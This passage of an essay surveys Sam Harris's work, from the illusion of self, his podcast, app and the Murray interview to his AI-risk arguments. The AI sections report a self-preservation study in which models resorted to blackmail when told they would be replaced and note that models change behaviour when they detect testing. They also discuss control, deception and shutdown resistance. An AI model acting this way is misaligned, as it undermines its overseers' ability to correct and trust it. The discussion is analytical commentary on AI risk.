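A skeptic can apply the same caution to Harris and argue that if a vision is poor evidence about God, a meditator's experience may be poor evidence about the self. Harris would answer that he is describing experience, not the cosmos. This reply is good but limited. Meditation can show that the feeling of "I" sometimes stops, but not that the feeling was false while it lasted. Some patients lose the sense that their left arm belongs to them after a stroke, but that doesn't make the arm an illusion.

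The philosopher Evan Thompson, who discussed the question with Harris in *Science in Solitude* (2021), prefers to call the self a construct rather than an illusion. In his view, the body and brain continually build the self, but that doesn't make it less real. Harris accepts that persons are real, so the two disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests.

In a review of *Waking Up*, the psychiatrist Matthew Nour (2017) agreed that the self "2 inches behind the eyes" is probably an illusion and liked the clear, personal writing. He objected that Harris wrote almost entirely about solitary meditation and psychedelic drugs, when people also lose themselves in art and in communal ceremonies, which religions are good at providing.

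### From books to audio

Harris complained to Dennett that trading 10,000-word essays was a poor way to settle anything. In an essay, he wrote, he could pile up misunderstandings for pages with no one to stop him, whereas in a conversation each side can correct the other at once. He had repeatedly asked Dennett for a recorded conversation and got one at a TED conference in Banff, Canada. It became episode 39 of Making Sense, *A Conversation with Daniel Dennett* (2016). Coyne, who agrees with Harris about free will, wrote in *Two guys walk into a bar. . . and discuss free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) that Dennett's review had left Harris "both blindsided and hurt."

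By then Harris's main work was his podcast, which he had started in September 2013 under the name Waking Up, a year before the book of that title. Guests have included the philosophers Peter Singer and David Chalmers, and episodes often run more than two hours. Harris later renamed the show Making Sense so people would not confuse it with his meditation app. In 2020 he published a selection of its conversations as a book, also called *Making Sense*.

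The podcast carries no advertising. Supporters at first gave through Patreon, a crowdfunding site. Harris was making tens of thousands of dollars a month there, according to *Patreon Bars Anti-Feminist for Racist Speech, Inciting Revolt*, a December 2018 news report archived by News Sniffer. That month Patreon removed several people, including Carl Benjamin, a YouTube commentator who had used racist language. Harris said he did not share their politics but suspected political bias. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2018), he refused to leave his funding to "the whims" of Patreon's moderators and asked supporters to subscribe on his own website.

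Listeners who don't subscribe now hear only the first part of most conversations. In the introduction to an episode on free will (Swell AI's *Transcript for #360 — We Really Don’t Have Free Will?*), Harris offers free accounts to anyone who cannot afford to pay. With the subscription model, no sponsor can punish him for an unpopular guest, but subscribers can still cancel, so he depends on the people who already like the show.

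### The meditation app

Harris launched the Waking Up app in September 2018. It has daily guided meditations, brief reminders called "Moments", and talks on subjects such as emotion and free will. Users learn mindfulness, or paying close attention to whatever they are experiencing, and related exercises from the Buddhist vipassana tradition. They also practice Dzogchen and loving-kindness meditation, in which they deliberately wish other people well. This mixture fits the book's argument, since beginners need some steadiness of attention before looking for the self is much use.

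As with the podcast, anyone who can't afford the app can have it free. In September 2020 Harris promised to give at least 10% of the app's profits, backdated to its launch, to charities that appear to do the most good per dollar. The company behind the app was the first to sign the corporate pledge of Giving What We Can, an organization that encourages people to donate a fixed share of their income. Because the pledge covers profits, the amount depends on costs as well as sales.

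### The Murray interview

Harris saw an advantage in conversation because each side can correct the other, but this requires someone who is able and willing to object. The podcast's most damaging controversy was about an interview with little such correction.

In April 2017 Harris interviewed Charles Murray, a political scientist and co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994). In it, he and Richard Herrnstein wrote that genes and environment probably both contribute to the difference in average IQ scores between black and white Americans. A month before the interview, protesters at Middlebury College in Vermont had shouted Murray down and injured a professor who was with him. Harris said he had once avoided Murray because of his reputation and now thought critics had treated him unjustly. He told listeners that the science behind Murray's main claims was well established.

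The psychologists Eric Turkheimer, Kathryn Paige Harden and Richard Nisbett answered in Vox that May. They accepted that IQ tests measure something real and that genes help explain differences between individuals. But they argued that there was no good evidence for a genetic contribution to the gap between racial groups, and criticized Harris for letting Murray present that idea as mainstream science. Richard Haier, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, defended Murray and Harris in Quillette.

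A little arithmetic shows why heritability within a group does not explain a gap between groups. IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points. Suppose that genes account for half of the variance within each of two groups and environment for the other half. The environmental part then has a standard deviation of

15 × √0.5 ≈ 10.6 points.

A gap of 10 points could be entirely environmental if the groups' average environments differed by 10/10.6, or about 0.94, of a standard deviation. That would be a large difference, but not an absurd one given America's history of slavery and segregation. In many countries average scores rose by around three points a decade during the 20th century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Murray's claim therefore needed separate evidence, though none of this proves that genes contribute nothing to the gap.

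The argument resumed in March 2018, when Ezra Klein, Vox's editor-at-large, wrote about the interview and Harris published their private emails. They debated on their podcasts that April. Harris argued that Vox had smeared him and Murray for discussing data honestly. He said he had little interest in racial differences, that equal rights do not depend on average scores, and that a society that makes facts unspeakable will be unprepared when they emerge. Klein answered that Americans had for centuries used claims about black inferiority to justify oppression, and that Murray was also an advocate who wanted to cut social programs. He thought Harris noticed tribal thinking in his critics but not in himself.

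Harris had good reason to defend Murray against a mob, but he vouched for the truth of Murray's claims as well as his right to speak, and those are separate questions. A host does not have to be an expert on every subject, but when a guest's claim is contested and could hurt people, the host should at least know the best objection, put it to the guest and tell listeners that qualified researchers disagree. The history Klein described cannot settle what causes a gap in test scores, but it is a reason to take more care. Harris did invite Harden onto the podcast, but only in 2020, three years after Murray's appearance.

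In 2018 the New York Times named Harris a member of the "intellectual dark web", a loose set of commentators who believed mainstream institutions were stifling debate. He broke with the group in November 2020, saying he was turning in his imaginary membership card. He objected that some members were entertaining President Trump's false claims of election fraud.

### The podcast and app in 2026

Harris still hosts Making Sense and releases episodes on Substack and his own site. Audible's *Making Sense with Sam Harris* dates episode 397 to January 1, 2025, and episode 469, Making Sense's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), came out on April 10, 2026, an average of slightly more than one episode a week. The conversation with Dawkins about his award was episode 481. Harris still often discusses politics and Islamism, along with consciousness and AI.

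The app company's hour-long documentary, *Unraveling the Dream*, came out on April 20, 2026, according to TView (2026). Jake Orthwein directed it, according to WeTrakr (2026), and it features the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Robin Carhart-Harris and the researcher Shamil Chandaria. The film discusses the novelist Aldous Huxley's hope, in *The Doors of Perception* (1954), that psychedelic drugs would make self-transcendence widely available and so change the culture.

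Psychedelics can interrupt the sense of self in people who have never meditated, which supports Harris's claim that this sense depends on brain activity. But ordinary perception also depends on brain activity, so the drugs' effects cannot show which state is more accurate.

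## How AI risk became a recurring theme

Harris had spent a decade writing about religion, ethics and the mind when he attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The institute is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Harris had often heard that nothing alarming would happen in AI for 50 or 100 years. In a recording transcribed as *Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled that almost nobody at the conference said this, and that even the people trying to build AI as safely as possible conceded that five to ten years could bring alarming progress.

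Edge's annual question for 2015 was about AI, and Harris answered it with a short essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015). It was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar situations. Harris thought "human level" AI was a false goal, because the computer he was typing on already beat him at memory and calculation. He expected an AGI to be better than people at everything it could do, unless engineers deliberately limited its abilities. It would then be a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

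In the essay, Harris began with the good outcome, a machine that does exactly what its owners want. He wrote that such a machine would make most labor unnecessary. A few people would become unimaginably rich and "the rest would be free to starve", unless governments shared out the wealth at once. He then turned to what he called the control problem. Most researchers now speak of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

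He also compared AI with synthetic biology, where he thought the most dangerous innovations are not the most tempting. In AI, the most powerful methods, such as letting a system improve itself, are also the riskiest, which helps explain why well-meaning people might take the risk.

### The TED talk

Harris turned the essay into a talk for TEDSummit in June 2016, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), which had more than six million views by 2024. He told the audience that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming must reject one of three assumptions:

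1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
3. Human intelligence is nowhere near the peak of what is possible.

For the first, Harris pointed to the brain, which is made of atoms yet can think flexibly. For the second, he pointed to the value of intelligence. People want to cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and he thought only something like a nuclear war could permanently stop them from building better computers. He said the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress is enough to get there eventually.

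That last step does not strictly follow, because progress can continue forever without passing a fixed limit, as it would if each year's improvement were half the size of the last. Harris therefore has to assume that progress won't level off too early. The brain is good evidence that matter can reach human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show how much further matter can go.

To explain his third assumption, Harris imagined a scale of intelligence with a chicken near the bottom, most people well above it and the mathematician John von Neumann a little higher. He said the scale very probably continues far beyond von Neumann. The physicist David Deutsch, who discussed the future of AI with Harris in the podcast episode *Surviving the Cosmos*, has long disagreed. He holds that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can, so a machine could surpass them only in speed and memory.

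Harris's talk contained a reply to this, which was that speed alone would be enough. He supposed that a machine was no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, but ran a million times faster because electronic circuits are that much faster than biochemical ones. In a week it would do

1 week × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 weeks ≈ 19,200 years

of human-level work, which he rounded to 20,000 years.

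The multiplication is right, but thinking is only part of research. Suppose that a tenth of a project consists of waiting for cells to grow or for machinery to arrive. A team that thinks a million times faster then finishes sooner by a factor of only

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000,000) ≈ 10.

Thinking for 20,000 years would not produce 20,000 years of medical progress. Such speed is more worrying in work that needs no laboratory, such as writing software or persuading people. Ten years later, Harris gave a better example, a conversation in which one speaker has the equivalent of two weeks to prepare each sentence.

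### From superintelligence to losing control

The three assumptions support only the claim that superintelligence will come. The danger depends on a separate claim, that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own" could destroy humanity. Harris illustrated it with ants. People don't hate ants and sometimes step over them on the sidewalk, but will kill them without a qualm to put up a building. A superintelligent machine could treat people with the same disregard, whether or not it was conscious.

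The comparison shows that a machine wouldn't have to be malicious to be dangerous, but it takes for granted that the machine wants to build something. People have goals because natural selection gave them hunger, fear and ambition, and none of the three assumptions implies that a machine would have similar drives. People would also design the machine, and could test it beforehand and keep a way to switch it off, whereas ants never had such control over people. Harris still had to show that superintelligent systems would have goals, that those goals would go wrong, and that nobody would be able to correct them in time.

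In 2016 he offered little support for this beyond saying that people probably have only one chance to get the initial conditions right for an AI that can change itself. That may justify worry, since a risk can be serious without being certain, but it doesn't justify his stronger remark that it is very difficult to see how AI won't destroy us or lead us to destroy ourselves.

Harris expected a winner-take-all race to build superintelligence, because a six-month lead at a million times human speed would be worth 500,000 years of work. He thought even rumors of a breakthrough could make governments panic. Some people hoped that machines would share human values because engineers would connect them directly to human brains. Harris replied that building a superintelligence on its own is probably easier than completing the neuroscience needed to merge with it, and that competitors in a race would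 do the easier thing first.

Harris called it a non sequitur to dismiss the risk because superintelligence was 50 years away, since nobody knew how long it would take to make such a system safe. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if aliens announced that they would arrive in 50 years, people would not wait 49 years to prepare. Harris was right that a distant date does not guarantee safety, but timing matters more than he allowed, because researchers who start decades early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine.

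### AI on the podcast

*Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) summarized the argument for the Future of Life Institute that October, and Harris was a guest on the institute's podcast in 2020 (*Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most*). By then AI was a regular subject on his own show. In episode 116, released in 2018, he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence since the early 2000s. They discussed alignment, the arms race and the difference between "is" and "ought", according to an episode description listed with *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (The Essential Sam Harris), the first part of a series drawn from the podcast's archive.

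Harris believes in moral truth, so the is–ought gap bears on whether a superintelligence would behave well. It might be expected to discover facts about how to live and act on them, but Yudkowsky has long argued that a machine could know exactly what makes people flourish and still have no interest in bringing it about. Harris's own theory gives him little reason to disagree, since he says there need be no imperative to be good. In the Edge essay he assumed that people would have to instill values in an AGI and asked whose values should count.

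Harris discussed AI again in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, with Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (episode 312). In June 2025 he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped write a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years (episode 420). That September, in *Can We Survive AI?*, Harris (2025) talked to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said that nobody was "anywhere near close" to aligning AI so that it would stay aligned once it became superintelligent.

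Harris is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In April 2026, he told the technology critic Tristan Harris (no relation) that he shared the case for serious worry "to some degree" (Harris, 2026). He also described himself as merely a consumer of AI news, and believed he had reached the right conclusions years earlier by reasoning philosophically about what intelligence is.

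Harris has continued to discuss AI since then. Of the show's 18 new numbered episodes from July 14 to November 11, 2026, three are mainly about AI. Harris asked Cameron Berg whether AI might already be conscious, discussed misalignment and loss of control with Ryan Greenblatt, and talked with the journalist Kevin Roose about the race to build AGI. He also interviewed Sherry Turkle about her book *Artificial Intimacy*. The free feed usually carries less than half an hour of a conversation, but it carried 92 minutes of the one with Greenblatt. AI is one of several recurring subjects, and Harris gave at least as much time to American politics in those months.

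### Will capable machines have goals of their own?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who debated Harris on the podcast in 2023, bluntly argued the opposing case that year in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it has no more desire to kill anyone than a toaster does. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued more carefully that evolution made humans both clever and hungry for power, but that someone could build a machine that is clever without wanting power. Shermer (2026) discussed this question with Pinker in late November in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

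Harris argues that some dangerous goals come with almost any task. As early as 2015, he asked what a superintelligence might do to ensure its own survival or get more computing power. A machine could resist being switched off even if it placed no value on its own life, because it can't finish its task when it is off. In 2026 he said that, given what intelligence is, "you should expect things like deception and manipulation."

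In the same conversation, Harris also argued that there are more ways to build an unaligned superintelligence than an aligned one, so nobody should expect to get an aligned one by chance. This is true, but engineers do not choose AI systems at random. There are also far more ways to misdial a telephone number than to dial it correctly, and most callers get through because they do not pick digits at random. Harris did limit his point to the case where nobody has worked out how to align such a system, so his argument depends on how well the engineers' methods work.

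Researchers can now test this experimentally, which they could not do in 2016. Tristan Harris described a test in which a model read in a fictional company's emails that the staff planned to replace it. Leading models from several companies resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96% of runs. Anthropic later trained a model that resorted to blackmail much less often, but Tristan Harris said that models had also become better at noticing when they were being tested and changed their behavior in response. Sam Harris called this "genuinely sinister."

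The blackmail test is good evidence against the toaster comparison, since nobody asked the models to blackmail anyone. It is weaker evidence that the models have lasting ambitions, because the researchers designed the situation to put a model's continued operation at stake. The models' awareness of being tested is more troubling, because it makes later good results harder to trust.

Harris has been less good at explaining why informed people disagree with him. In an April 2026 conversation with Tristan Harris, he said he had "no theory of mind" for people who aren't worried about anything, from unemployment to misalignment. Tristan Harris suggested that some were lying and that others had salaries that depended on optimism. But Sam Harris later gave a good explanation himself. He said optimists would probably reply that engineers had detected the bad behavior, would fix it, and could eventually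 use AI to catch problems in other AI. He compared this to whack-a-mole.

This is how engineers made aircraft and many other dangerous machines safer, and it deserves a better answer than a remark about people's incentives. Harris's best answer is still the one he gave in 2016, that the makers of a self-improving system may not get a second chance. Optimists therefore have to show that the first serious failure will be small enough to survive.

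### How soon?

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, was Harris's guest in episode 453. He has long argued that a system can't learn to reason about causes just by finding patterns in data. Cal Newport (2026) is more dismissive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build superintelligence, that larger language models will not be nearly enough, and that talk of AI improving itself is a way to avoid the technical questions. At the other extreme, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, though he agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities that would make them more useful at work.

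None of this would have changed Harris's argument in 2016, since he said then that the date was irrelevant, and he still holds that view. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, became alarmed only when progress suddenly sped up. Harris told Tristan Harris that this reason for alarm had always seemed to him a non sequitur. But changing forecasts have affected how he talks about the risk. In *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), he told the philosopher William MacAskill that he had used 50 years in his TED talk for the sake of argument, though it had seemed plausible, and that nobody he knew of still talked in those terms.

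All three assumptions from 2016 look stronger in late 2026. In 2025, AI performed at the level of a Mathematical Olympiad winner, which very few researchers had predicted three years earlier, and it now finds flaws in software that human developers missed for decades. These results are strong evidence that information processing in machines can do work that once required human intelligence. Companies have also kept improving their systems, at enormous expense. MacAskill said in March that AI could do software tasks that take a person a few hours, and that this length was doubling every four to six months. At that rate, three hours in March would become roughly eight to twelve hours by November. Harris also addressed how far humans are from the peak of intelligence. He noted that chatbots now fail to pass for human partly because they answer too quickly and too well, and he called this "narrow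 superintelligence." Pearl and Newport can still argue that general superintelligence requires new ideas, but a wait of a century has become much harder to believe in, and none of this progress shows that people would be able to control such a system.

### What Harris asks of companies and governments

Harris has become more critical of AI companies. He said in April that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had once been as worried as anyone. In his view, a "wanton reach for trillions of dollars" had replaced their original aim of building AI safely for everyone's benefit. He was less critical of Anthropic, which had given up a Pentagon contract over terms it could not accept and had kept a model with dangerous hacking abilities from general release. He thought the company had a "slightly different ethic" but noted that he had never met its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

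His main complaint is that the people in charge of AI development admit the danger and carry on. In the December 2025 episode *More From Sam*, Harris (2025) said that AI leaders often put the chance of destroying humanity at around 20%. He compared them with the Manhattan Project scientists, who considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and judged the chance to be tiny. He said everyone would be appalled if those scientists had thought the chance was 10% and gone ahead.

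Nobody can calculate the risk from AI the way physicists could calculate that one, and Harris admitted that there is no way to know the real odds. His argument doesn't depend on them, because it is about how people should act on their own beliefs. He argues that someone who sincerely thinks there is a one-in-five chance of killing everyone needs an extraordinary reason to continue.

The usual argument against slowing AI development is that somebody worse will get there first. Sam Harris takes this seriously and put it forcefully to Tristan Harris, asking how a democracy could justify being slow and careful if a two-month lead could mean winning the world. He then repeated a reply he credited to Tristan Harris, that America was also first with social media and it is hard to say what it won. The reply is convincing if the winner can't control the technology, but less so if alignment turns out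 to be manageable, because then it would matter a great deal who was ahead.

In 2016 Harris called for something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and keep AI aligned with human interests, rather than to build superintelligence. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international halt, he still doesn't ask governments to stop AI development, and he has said that stopping is not "in the cards under any regime." He wants an American president to unite the world's democracies and offer China cooperation on shared dangers, backed by a threat to move supply chains out of China and plunge it "back into poverty." He blames President Trump above all for making such an alliance impossible.

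The plan could backfire, because China might respond to a threat of ruin by racing harder, especially if its leaders thought AI would free them from dependence on foreign trade. Harris gave 50-50 odds that America would bomb China if China got a perfectly obedient superintelligence first. He doubts that governments will cooperate without a shock, and said a Chernobyl-scale disaster might now be the best case if it got the two countries to negotiate.

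He also wants governments to prepare for the harm AI could do even if it works perfectly. He treats alignment as the scariest problem but says it is "fully divorceable" from unemployment, concentrated wealth, misinformation and deliberate misuse. He suggested leaving alignment out when trying to persuade skeptics, since it still sounds like science fiction to most people. In his 2025 example of job loss, a studio makes a perfect summer film on a laptop for $14, and nobody gets paid to shoot it, edit it or cater the set.

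Harris is vaguer about remedies. He has said it is uncertain whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be the right answer, and he called the research on it ambiguous. In April he complained that the United States had essentially no AI regulation, but Tristan Harris made the specific proposals in that conversation, such as making it a crime to let an AI system rewrite itself without human involvement.

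He has also left open whether machines can suffer. In *AI Friends & Enemies*, a 2025 episode, he and the psychologist Paul Bloom discussed what it means to attribute consciousness to AI. In March 2026, Harris told MacAskill that he was not prejudging the question but doubted that most people would come to care, joking that even the Dalai Lama would not "shed a tear about digital minds." Harris has a strong reason to want an answer, because he holds that morality concerns the well-being of every conscious creature, which would include a conscious machine.
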